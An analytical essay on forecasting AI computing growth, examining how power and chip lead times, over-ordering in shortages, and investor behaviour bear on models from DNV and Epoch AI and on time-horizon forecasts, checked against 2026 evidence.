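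### DNV's model and the smooth grid

A system dynamics model simulates such loops directly. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it. The DNV model by Özgün and colleagues runs from 1980 to 2060 and contains nine main feedback loops. It limits new data centres to whichever of power and chips is scarcer, and has separate figures for AI and general-purpose data centres.

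| Loop | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Grid expansion | Reinforcing | Higher electricity demand leads to grid investment, which later allows more data centres |
| Pressure build-up | Reinforcing | Limits on building leave demand unmet, so developers want to build even more |
| Chip production | Reinforcing | More chip orders raise total output, which lowers costs and prices and increases demand |
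| Moore's law | Reinforcing | Smaller transistors raise efficiency and profits, which pay for more chips and further shrinking |
| Quality degradation | Reinforcing | Oversupply cuts profits and service quality, which shrinks the market further |
| Capacity adjustment | Balancing | New data centres narrow the gap between demand and supply |
| Efficiency gains | Balancing | High energy costs push operators towards more efficient chips |
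| Economies of scale | Balancing | High capital costs lead operators to build larger sites, which cost less per computation |
| Price moderation | Balancing | Lower prices enlarge the market, which eases competition and lets prices recover |

The share of their plans that developers can build can be a misleading measure of supply because of the pressure build-up loop. If developers plan 10 gigawatts and the grid can power 6, they can build 60 percent of their plans. If the shortage leads them to plan 15, the share falls to 40 percent, even though the grid can still power 6.

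In the main run, the grid can add up to 15 gigawatts a year, which is always enough. When Özgün and colleagues cut the available power, AI data centres shrink in proportion, while general-purpose ones hardly change. But they write in the same discussion that competition for power affects general-purpose centres too, so the result for those centres is uncertain.

The model's results also depend on chip performance. Doubling or halving energy efficiency strongly affects costs, and AI's energy demand changes in proportion to efficiency. Doubling the computing power of each die adds little to energy demand, but halving it drastically reduces energy demand, presumably because computation becomes so expensive that people buy much less of it.

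The grid is sufficient in the main run largely because data-centre energy demand grows only about 4 percent a year, a little more than quadrupling between 2025 and 2060. Recent growth has been far faster. The world's AI chips needed about 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and their computing power has been multiplying by about 2.5 each year. According to DNV's *Chart of the month* (2026), computation per unit of energy doubles every three years. At those rates, AI's power needs would double every year, adding 10 gigawatts in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The need for new power would therefore pass 15 gigawatts a year in 2027. If that figure covers only North America, which has almost half of the world's capacity, the need there would pass it in 2028.

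Özgün and colleagues had reason to be cautious about extrapolating. In 1999 a *Forbes* article predicted that computers and the internet would use nearly half of American electricity within a decade. By the mid-2000s they used only a few percent, partly because equipment had become more efficient. Growth in AI's power use will also slow at some point, but a model in which growth has already slowed can't show whether the grid caused the slowdown.

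The assumption of smooth grid growth is a more serious problem for forecasting dates. Özgün and colleagues acknowledge that regulation and investment cycles make real expansion uneven. Suppose developers need 15 gigawatts a year, and a new set of transmission lines adds 60 gigawatts every four years. The average supply is exactly 15 gigawatts a year, so a model that assumes smooth growth predicts no wait. But a project that is ready just after one set of lines fills up must wait four years for the next, and the average wait is two years.

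Treating the grid as a single pool hides shortages in the same way. Suppose developers want 6 gigawatts of data centres in Virginia and 4 gigawatts elsewhere, but the grid can power 2 gigawatts in Virginia and 8 gigawatts elsewhere. A single calculation for the whole country shows enough power for all 10 gigawatts. Calculating each place separately shows that the grid can power only 2 + 4 = 6 gigawatts, unless developers are willing to move.

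DNV's 2025 outlook forecasts much higher energy use than the model's main run. It has data-centre energy use growing fourfold by 2040, to 5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI's share alone rising from 3 percent in 2040 to 11 percent in 2060. The comparison isn't exact, because the main run's charts cover North America, but the difference is too large for the main run to be a good guide to DNV's current view.

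Other forecasters also disagree about the pace of growth. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts that data center demand will almost quadruple by 2035, to 2,354 terawatt-hours, or 7 percent of the world's electricity. Rystad Energy expects 4 percent that year. If BloombergNEF's growth takes ten years, the gap between the two forecasts equals four or five years of growth. Delays may account for part of the gap. Rystad Energy reviews each announced project and expects more than half of the planned capacity not to open by 2035 because of grid queues, slow equipment deliveries and permits.

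### GATE and the price of haste

In DNV's model, spending more money cannot overcome a data centre's shortage of power or chips. *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from Epoch AI, makes the opposite simplification that companies can expand computing as fast as they like, although fast expansion is very expensive. Investment in computing allows AI to automate more work, automation raises economic output, and part of that output pays for more computing. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time, with less weight on later years.

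The cost of expansion depends on x, the computing added per year as a share of the computing that already exists. Compared with buying a small quantity at the normal price, each unit costs

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

times as much. The timescale a is 2 years by default, and the exponent χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. Adding 10 percent a year then costs 1.3 times the normal price per unit, adding 50 percent costs 3.75 times, and adding 100 percent costs 10 times. If companies spend as much in a year as all the existing computing is worth, they add only 37 percent to it. Doubling that budget raises the addition to 52 percent.

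Unlike a simple delay, the formula accounts for manufacturers having to pay overtime, outbid other buyers for machines and use less suitable suppliers when everyone wants more chips at once. It also gives the planner a reason to spread investment over several years, as real companies do.

But the size of the premium is largely guesswork. GATE allows an exponent between 3 and 5, on the grounds that chip supply must be harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which the exponent is 2. In GATE, 30 percent of computing wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so growth of 2.5 times a year requires enough new computing to replace that loss as well as to expand the total. That growth costs about 5 times the normal price at an exponent of 3, 14 times at 4, and 39 times at 5.

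The default in GATE's formula looks too steep for recent history. It implies that the tripling of the world's AI computing in 2025 would have cost about 18 times the normal price per unit. Prices were high, but probably not that high. Even a memory company with an 86 percent gross margin charged only about seven times its production cost.

The appendix can also mislead users who want to adjust these settings. In one example, the timescale is one year, the exponent is 2, and companies invest as much as the existing computing is worth. The appendix states that adjustment costs take about 70 percent of the investment, but they take about 27 percent under GATE's formula, and the other 73 percent becomes new computing.

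GATE's biggest omission for forecasting is waiting time. Its equation for the stock of computing is

change in computing = computing bought now − 0.3 × existing computing,

so chips start work the moment someone pays for them. The two-year timescale comes from VerWey's figures for how long fabs take to build, but it doesn't make anyone wait two years. It only sets how fast companies can expand before costs rise steeply. A company in GATE that wants twice as much computing next month can have it at a high enough price. In reality no price will produce a working fab next month.

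GATE models chip retirement as a single-stage delay, which has the same weakness as before. At its continuous rate of 30 percent a year, about 26 percent of any batch of chips is gone after one year, and some of the batch remains after ten. The rate comes from a study of 18,688 processors in the Titan supercomputer, which found that they lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. The study covers only breakdowns in one machine, and owners who are short of chips may use functioning ones for much longer.

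GATE also expresses every addition as a share of existing computing, so growing at a given percentage costs the same premium whatever the industry's size. In a real grid, doubling from 100 to 200 gigawatts may be very hard even if doubling from 10 to 20 was fairly easy. GATE's closing discussion lists electricity and chip-making capacity among the limits that its costs don't fully capture.

A forecaster could add a delay to GATE by replacing computing bought now with computing bought D years ago, while keeping the premium for haste. In GATE's standard version, this might change the results less than expected, because the planner knows the future. A planner who knows in 2027 how much computing the world will want in 2030 can order it in time. The delay would then matter mainly in the first few years, when arrivals depend on orders placed before the simulation began.

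The wait matters much more when demand comes as a surprise. GATE has an optional setting in which the planner doesn't know how much work AI will be able to automate and learns this as AI improves. If the planner learns that AI can automate more than expected, it can start adding computing at once and pay extra for speed. The companies that ran short of chips in 2026 could also pay extra, but they still had to wait years for new fabs.

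## Why late supply produces shortages and surpluses

Companies that run short of chips or power order more and then wait years for delivery. The shortage and high prices continue while they wait, so they and their competitors keep ordering. When the new capacity opens, there may be far more of it than they need.

Suppose an industry has 100 units of capacity, of which 10 wear out each year, and new capacity takes two years to arrive. Demand has long been 100, so investors order 10 replacements a year. In year 1 demand jumps to 120 and stays there. The table compares investors who order replacements plus that year's gap between demand and capacity with investors who also subtract extra capacity already on order.

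| Year | Orders, looking only at the gap | Capacity | Orders, counting the supply line | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 120 | 10 | 120 |
| 4 | 0 | 140 | 10 | 120 |
| 5 | 0 | 140 | 10 | 120 |
| 6 | 0 | 130 | 10 | 120 |
| 7 | 10 | 120 | 10 | 120 |
| 8 | 20 | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| 9 | 20 | 110 | 10 | 120 |

Investors who look only at the gap still see a shortage of 20 in year 2, so they order for it a second time and capacity overshoots to 140. They then order nothing for three years, not even replacements, which causes a new shortage in year 8. If they keep following this rule, shortages and surpluses will alternate indefinitely, even though demand hasn't changed since year 1. With a four-year delay, they would order for the same gap four times, and capacity would peak at 180.

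Counting the supply line prevents the surplus but doesn't shorten the wait. Capacity reaches 120 in year 3 either way.

When many companies invest separately, they can easily ignore the supply line as a group, even if each keeps track of its own orders. If five chipmakers each see the gap of 20 and each builds 10, together they add 50.

### The beer game and the cobweb

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987, final version 1989) tested whether people take account of orders still on the way when they placed those orders themselves. Four players ran the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Each week they shipped what they could and decided how much to order, and the beer took several weeks to arrive. Each week, a case in stock cost 50 cents and a case owed to a customer cost a dollar. The players couldn't talk to each other, and only the retailer saw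 customer demand, which rose from 4 cases a week to 8 in week 5 and stayed there.

Sterman collected 48 games and analysed the 11 with reliable records, which were played by 44 MIT students and business executives. The teams' costs averaged ten times the lowest cost he could reach in simulations with a simple ordering rule and the same information. Customers' weekly orders had risen by only 4 cases, but the factories' weekly orders peaked at an average of 32 cases.

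The same kind of rule, with different settings for each player, explained about 71 percent of the variation in what people ordered:

orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line).

Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player counts. Both equal 1 in the benchmark. The players' average β was 0.34, and only 5 of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of their supply line.

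One factory player ignored all the beer already on order and ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall every week. Beer took three weeks to arrive, so by then the player had ordered roughly twice what was missing. Orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. Another factory player faced much larger swings in incoming orders but counted all the beer already on order, and that player's own orders rose by less than the incoming ones.

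Players in the games with the highest costs also tended to keep the worst records, so those Sterman left out probably did slightly worse than those he analysed. But the game has no prices, and a company planning a fab has much longer to think than a player who must order every few minutes. Sterman didn't believe that real managers forget their own orders, but he expected the problem in markets where nobody can see everyone else's orders, such as commercial construction and electronic components.

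In the cobweb model, which economists developed in the 1930s, prices cause similar swings. Suppose a normal wheat crop of 100 units sells for $10 a unit. Consumers buy 10 fewer units for each dollar the price is above $10, and farmers plant 8 more units for each dollar the previous year's price was above that. A bad harvest of 80 pushes the price up to $12. Farmers respond by planting 116, which pushes the price down to $8.40, so they plant 87 the next year and the price rises to about $11.30. Each swing is 80 percent as large as the last. If farmers planted 12 more units per dollar instead of 8, each swing would be 20 percent larger than the last. In general, the swings grow when producers respond to price more strongly than buyers do.

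The cobweb model assumes that farmers don't learn from the pattern. If enough of them noticed it and planted more when prices were low, the cycle would end. Results from the beer game suggest that such a pattern is hard for participants to notice. After each game, Sterman asked the players to draw what customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise and fall and blamed the customers for it, though the players had caused the swings themselves. A forecaster who sees only a factory's order book could make the same mistake.

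### Memory chips and gas turbines

Memory makers went from a severe surplus to a severe shortage in about three years. Revenue at the American company Micron fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, when its chips cost more to make than they sold for. Customers had too much stock after buying heavily during the pandemic, and sales of phones and PCs were falling. CNAS found that the manufacturers cut their investment just as ChatGPT was creating new demand.

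By July 2026 one memory company's gross margin was 86 percent, and buyers had started to adapt. In January, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had predicted that sales of PCs and phones would barely grow because memory was expensive (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In June he said that PC makers might use less memory and lower their specifications (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026).

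Producers are responding more slowly. Van Gerven (2026), in *Semiconductor capex to jump 20 percent in 2026*, cites estimates that the world's chipmakers invested $166 billion in 2025 and would invest $200 billion in 2026, with memory makers accounting for the largest share. A memory fab approved in 2026 will probably open in 2028 or 2029. DIGITIMES Asia's *Semicon China 2026* reports that the consultancy IBS sees a risk of a downturn in the chip cycle in 2028, about when those fabs would start to open.

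Late supply explains only part of the memory cycle. The 2023 surplus came partly from a real fall in demand, and nobody in 2022 could have been expected to plan for ChatGPT. But the delay in adding supply made the consequences last longer, because fabs that companies chose not to build in 2023 couldn't add to supply in 2025.

The American gas-turbine boom around 2000 fits the over-ordering explanation better. High electricity prices and newly opened markets attracted many developers at once, and each could build a plant in two or three years. The country added nearly 237 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, most of it by 2005, according to the US Energy Information Administration. In 2005 its combined-cycle plants, the efficient kind that developers had favoured, produced only about 35 percent of what they could have produced running all year, partly because gas was expensive.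 Two large developers filed for bankruptcy, Mirant in 2003 and Calpine in 2005.

Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, blames this kind of overbuilding partly on forecasts of how much electricity computers would need. He writes that the coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would use half of America's electricity by 2020, that officials believed it, and that investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded plants. But developers had other reasons to build, including the high prices, so the forecasts were probably only a small part of the cause.

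Later forecasts went wrong in a similar way. Özgün and colleagues report that data centres' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, rose by 56 percent over the next five years and then barely grew. At the pace of the first five years, it would have increased eightfold by 2015, but it increased a little over threefold. In 2015 researchers predicted that use would triple within a decade, but through the rest of the 2010s it stayed at 1 to 2 percent of the world's electricity. Companies had learned to run several jobs on each server, cool their buildings more efficiently and move work from small sites to large ones.

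### Orders that overstate demand

A shortage gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose customers need 100 chips a month and the only supplier can make 60, which it divides in proportion to orders. A customer that wants its full amount will order 1.67 times what it needs. If every customer does this, orders rise to 167 and the supplier can fill only 36 percent of them, so next time customers order 278. When output finally reaches 100, customers no longer need to exaggerate, and orders fall by almost two-thirds, from 278 to 100, even though customers are using more chips.

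Suppliers know that customers exaggerate how much they need, so they plan for less than customers tell them, as TSMC does. A customer that expects this has a reason to exaggerate more. A supplier will build too much if it corrects too little for the exaggeration, and will prolong the shortage if it corrects too much.

Buyers can also order early. Taiwanese chip companies' combined sales in June 2026 were 73.9 percent higher than a year before, compared with a five-year average of 22.9 percent. KGI's *Semiconductor firms registered above-average sales growth in June amid rising AI demand* (2026) attributes the increase to AI and to customers buying ahead of expected price rises. These were real sales, but some of them would otherwise have been made in later months.

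Grid requests exaggerate demand even more, because a request costs little. If three developers compete to build a data centre for the same AI company and each applies at four sites, utilities receive twelve requests for one data centre. Each utility sees only the requests it receives, so it can't easily tell which are duplicates. In Texas, most of the requests Oncor had received dropped out once developers had to show that they had land and money. Lovins reports that developers in northern Virginia had contracts for 40 gigawatts, about eight times what the area's data centres were using. Contracts are a firmer commitment than requests, but that much demand would take many years to appear.

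### TSMC's revised equipment forecast

At the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in September 2026, Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said the company had sharply raised its forecast of the equipment it needed. Compared with the end of 2025, the forecast was 50% higher a quarter later and 90% higher by July, according to 林 (2026), in *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％*. Hou said he had not seen demand grow so fast in 30 years. TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction, compared with four or five at a time in the past, but still couldn't meet demand.

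Taipei Times (2026) mistakenly reported the 90 percent increase as a rise in TSMC's spending. TSMC's 2026 budget rose by only about 15 percent, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* also points out the mismatch. Timing probably explains much of the difference, since TSMC will pay for many of the extra machines after 2026.

The equipment forecast also changes by a larger percentage than demand for chips, because chipmakers buy machines mainly to expand. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 units of capacity and plans to reach 125 next year, which takes 25 units of new machines. If it raises its target to 147.5, it needs 47.5 units of new machines. Its equipment forecast has risen by 90 percent, but its capacity target has risen by only 18 percent.

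TSMC has good reasons to think the demand behind its forecast is real. Wei admitted in January that he was "very nervous" about it. He spent months questioning the cloud companies that buy from his customers, and said they showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. TSMC also checks that data centres will be ready for its chips. By July it expected its 2026 revenue to grow by slightly more than 40 percent.

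Some buyers also seem to be protecting themselves against another shortage. The chip designer MediaTek has asked TSMC and the packaging company ASE for more capacity from 2027 to 2029, according to Taipei Times. MediaTek may expect to need all of it, but a company that only feared a shortage would make the same request. Wei said in June that machines for making advanced chips were scarce because equipment makers lacked parts, which gives TSMC a similar reason to ask its own suppliers for machines early and in large numbers. The following month TSMC's finance chief said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion, so it's unclear how serious the scarcity was.

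Most of the increase is probably real, because TSMC had already adjusted its customers' requests downward. Sales of chipmaking equipment will help check this. They reached $135.1 billion worldwide in 2025, up 15 percent, according to SEMI, an industry association. If TSMC's forecast reflects firm plans, sales should grow much faster in 2027, unless parts shortages hold them back. Even if they do grow that fast, customers who want the chips today may not want as many in 2028.

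### Is the industry building too much?

Lovins warned in May 2025 that a "speculative surge" could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of unneeded investment in power. He expected that developers would never build many of the proposed data centres, and that some they did build would fail. The three main American credit-rating agencies had warned in 2024 that demand might be much lower than announced, partly because equipment would become more efficient. A power plant lasts for decades, so if a data centre closes or never opens, other electricity customers may have to pay for the plant.

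His warning has held up well for grid requests but less well for AI's power use. He estimated that AI used about 3.3 gigawatts on average in 2023 and emphasised how little this added to the world's total. By January 2026, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the growth is too large to dismiss.

The evidence for a lasting shortage of chips is also strong. TSMC expected demand for AI wafers to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to The Star's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026). Its capacity for advanced packaging was growing by more than 80 percent a year, or at least tenfold over the same four years, but packaging was still short in July. On November 23 Hou said that the industry's growth hadn't changed, and DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) described advanced capacity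 as still short. Hou had a reason to sound optimistic, because he was speaking at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to support confidence in the economy. The rise in chip rents is more independent evidence than his statement.

Lovins could still be right about power even if chips remain scarce. A chip shortage limits how many data centres can open, which could leave some new power plants without the customers they were built for. But the long wait for gas turbines limits how fast anyone can overbuild gas plants.

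A shortage in 2026 doesn't rule out a surplus in 2028. In year 2 of the table, the shortage was as large as in year 1, but investors were already ordering too much. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure whether there would be a dip before then.

Fast growth makes over-ordering harder to detect and a slowdown more dangerous. If demand grew 2.5 times a year, it would absorb the table's surplus of 20 units in about two months. But if companies ordered capacity two years ahead, expecting that growth to continue, and demand then grew only 1.5 times a year, capacity after two years would be 6.25 times today's level and demand only 2.25 times. About 64 percent of the capacity would be idle. In an industry where growth slowed from 20 percent a year to 10 percent, only 16 percent would be idle. Real surpluses would be smaller, because companies would cancel unfinished projects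 and lower prices would attract more users.

Some signs can help to tell lasting demand from protective orders.

| Sign to watch | If demand is lasting | If buyers are protecting themselves | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers ask for larger deposits | Most buyers pay | Many withdraw | Most of Oncor's requests failed to qualify |
| Waiting times get shorter | Buyers keep their orders | Buyers cancel duplicates | Too early to tell for chips |
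| New chips arrive in large numbers | Rents for older chips hold up | Rents for older chips fall | B200 rents rising, with some reports of unsold servers |
| Customers receive their chips | They soon put them to work | Chips pile up in storage | Unclear, because some chips also wait for power |

For chips, waiting times are probably the most useful of these signs. As long as everyone has to wait, buyers with duplicate orders lose little by keeping them. TSMC's new 3-nanometre fabs open in 2027 and 2028, and if they shorten the wait, those buyers will have to choose between cancelling the extra orders and paying for chips they don't need.

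## Forecasts with lead times, checked against events

In 2025 two groups of researchers worked out how slower growth in computing would change the dates in AI forecasts. One group expected longer lead times to push a trillion-dollar stock of AI hardware from about 2030 to about 2035. The other calculated that slower growth would delay AI that can do a month of human work from 2029 to 2033. None of those dates has come, but evidence from 2026 can test the assumptions behind both forecasts.

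### One more year for each tenfold increase

The first forecast comes from *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. They started with OpenAI, which they thought had a little over $15 billion of computing. Its yearly spending on computing had risen from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, so they assumed that its stock of computing was growing 2.2 times a year.

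The more computing a company wants to add, the longer it takes. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a much larger expansion needs buildings, power plants and eventually fabs.

| What the company needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
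| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho summarise this as roughly one more year for every tenfold increase in computing. That is a fair summary, since a straight line through the middle of each row, excluding rented chips, gives a little over a year. Some rows are debatable. Four to five years for a fab fits TSMC's second Arizona fab but is longer than the two to three years TSMC gives for building one. For power plants, Edelman and Ho chose the low end of a historical range of two to six years because they expected AI companies to pay to get around some of the usual obstacles.

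Edelman and Ho argue that longer lead times will slow growth because investors won't let companies order early enough to compensate. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers didn't take the figure seriously. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps ten times as much computing, wait to see what the products earn once it is running, and then decide whether to fund the next tenfold increase. Each round takes longer than the one before because the lead time has grown. They call GATE's result dubious because its planner would invest $25 trillion at once.

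They also allowed that a company could keep enlarging its training runs while its total computing grew more slowly, by giving training a bigger share of the total. They thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, so rapid AI progress in 2026 is not evidence against their forecast.

### The arithmetic gives 2032

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfolds. At 2.2 times a year it takes

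ln 67 ÷ ln 2.2 = 5.3 years,

which ends in late 2030 if the count starts in mid-2025. One extra year per tenfold then adds 1.8 years, and the date becomes the second half of 2032. The published forecast is about 2035.

Edelman and Ho write that the delays "accumulate", which might mean that the first tenfold increase takes one extra year and the second takes two, but even that isn't enough.

| Rule | Delay | Trillion-dollar stock |
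|---|---|---|
| Lead times stay the same | None | Late 2030 |
| 4 extra months per tenfold | 7 months | Mid-2031 |
| 8 extra months per tenfold | 15 months | Early 2032 |
| 1 extra year per tenfold | 22 months | Second half of 2032 |
| 1 extra year for the first tenfold, 2 for the second | 32 months | Mid-2033 |
| Published forecast | About 5 years | About 2035 |

A forecast of 2035 would require each tenfold increase to take about 2.7 years longer than it does on the current trend. The rows for 4 and 8 months are included because the article says near the end that lead times might rise by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, as though eight months had been its main estimate. The article's table better supports an estimate of one year.

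Taken literally, their reasoning about investors leads to roughly the published date. By the pattern in their table, an order that brings the stock to $150 billion takes about 3.5 years to arrive. Investors then watch the revenue for a year, and the order that brings the stock to $1 trillion takes another 4.5 years. The total is nine years, ending in 2034. Edelman and Ho don't describe this calculation, so it is only a guess at where 2035 came from. But it shows how much the forecast depends on investors ordering nothing while they wait. The stock would grow about 1.8 times a year if each tenfold increase took one extra year, but only about 1.5 times a year on the way to 2035.

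### Tying the length of tasks to computing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) addresses whether slower growth in computing also slows AI progress, using METR's time horizon as the measure of progress. A horizon of one hour means that an AI succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A stricter version requires success 80 percent of the time. METR (2026) found that the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a 3.3-fold increase each year.

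In the model, the horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need computing too. If a company splits its computing between training and experiments in constant proportions, then

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research computing.

Here research computing means training and experiments together, without the computing that serves customers. γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training computing grows by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The horizon and computing had both grown at steady rates, so Whitfill and colleagues concluded that everything in front of the last term must be a constant. They could then forecast with

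future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past computing growth) × future computing growth.

These growth rates are continuous, so halving the rate turns fourfold growth a year into twofold growth. If a company's research computing slowed from quadrupling each year to doubling, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

The test of this idea used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each comes in several sizes that differ in training computing but not in algorithms. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against training computing on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95 percent after a correction for models trained with an inefficient mix of data and model size. The slope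 was 0.454, so ten times the training computing gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The test supports the model only weakly. It covers two families, and the researchers estimated many horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. The line also flattens a little at the top, which would mean that extra computing helps less as models grow. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that flattening, the delay in reaching week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

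The constant itself looks about right for the period they studied. Their slope and an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI give 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89. OpenAI's research computing and its horizon had grown at almost the same rate, which would make the constant close to 1.

The forecast bases future computing on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–30 rate. In this scenario, computing keeps close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. AI reaches month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that level later and more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. A milestone that AI would reach in 2027 isn't delayed.

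Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative and acknowledge its main assumption, that computing for experiments is the only limit on research into algorithms, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more hardware. In an appendix, they add human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Halving the growth of computing then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. This estimate assumes that the research workforce keeps growing at the pace of human hiring.

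### The case for growth until 2030

Other researchers had mostly concluded that physical limits would not stop growth before 2030. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined electricity, chip production, training data and the time signals take to travel between chips. They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large panel of experts, also treats continued growth to 2030 as possible, though not certain.

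These estimates are compatible with a forecast of slower growth, because Sevilla and colleagues asked what companies could build and left open whether anyone would pay for it. Edelman and Ho took up that question a year later. If nobody pays for such a training run in 2030, the claim that it was feasible could still be true.

The largest planned sites would make a run of that size feasible. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. Each H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days they would do about 2.5 × 10^28 operations. If the largest site's computing capacity then grew 3.3-fold a year, its recent rate, a run in early 2030 could reach 2.8 × 10^29. The growth after 2028 is doubtful. Even if efficiency kept improving at its recent rate, such a site would need around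 10 gigawatts, so a company would more likely spread the run over several campuses.

### The score in late 2026

| Claim | When it can be judged | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-dollar stock in about 2035 (Edelman and Ho) | 2030 to 2035 | Not due, and no slowdown visible yet |
| Investors wait for returns before each larger order (Edelman and Ho) | Now | Refuted in its strict form |
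| Month-long tasks at 50 percent in 2033 (Whitfill and colleagues) | 2027 to 2033 | Not due, but AI is on course to be years early |
| Horizon grows in proportion to computing (Whitfill and colleagues) | Now | Doesn't fit 2025–26 |
| Run of 2 × 10^29 operations feasible by 2030 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2030 | Not due, and on course |

The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Colossus had about 100,000 H100-equivalents when it opened, and Meta's Prometheus, the largest in May 2026, had 760,000. Part of that growth comes from better chips, whose performance per dollar has been rising 49 percent a year. Spending on the largest site therefore grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year (3.3 ÷ 1.49). Edelman and Ho expected growth to slow from that same rate.

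The record is too noisy to rule out a mild slowdown. Epoch AI randomly varied its estimates of size and opening date 1,000 times, and most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. If spending grew 1.8 times a year, the pace implied by one extra year per tenfold increase, the record would grow about 2.7 times a year, well inside that range. If spending grew 1.5 times a year, the pace that leads to 2035, the record would grow about 2.3 times a year, at the bottom of the range. Most of these data centres also opened or were well under way before Edelman and Ho made their forecast, so they provide little evidence of what investors did afterwards.

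Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and nothing much larger to open until the second half of 2027. By then the record for the largest AI data center will be about a year behind its trend. Two very large sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion, should bring it most of the way back to the trend around the start of 2028. A forecaster who looked only at the summer of 2027 would see a slowdown caused mostly by the completion dates of a few projects.

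The same dates allow a rough test of whether each tenfold increase takes longer than the last. The record should take 22 months to go from 100,000 to 1.1 million, which is expected in July 2026. Going from 370,000, the record in October 2025, to 3.7 million should take about 27 months, and going from 200,000 to 2 million about 31. These increases take five to nine months longer than the first, which supports Edelman and Ho's argument that growth is slowing, but not by the full year they suggest. The result depends on the sites compared, and Epoch AI warns that future sites are more likely to open late than early.

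One lead time in their article already looks too long. They cited 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, four to five years after the start. If Hyperion holds the record in January 2028, a large part of it will have opened about two years earlier than they cited, although their date may refer to the finished campus.

### Anthropic's contracts and the investors who were supposed to wait

The papers Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public provide a more direct test of the claim about investors. On November 2, 2026, it disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments, mainly for computing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). A week earlier, Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) had reported a much lower figure from the first version of the filing, though the two totals may not cover the same contracts. EconoTimes'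 *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment on November 10 raised the commitments to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

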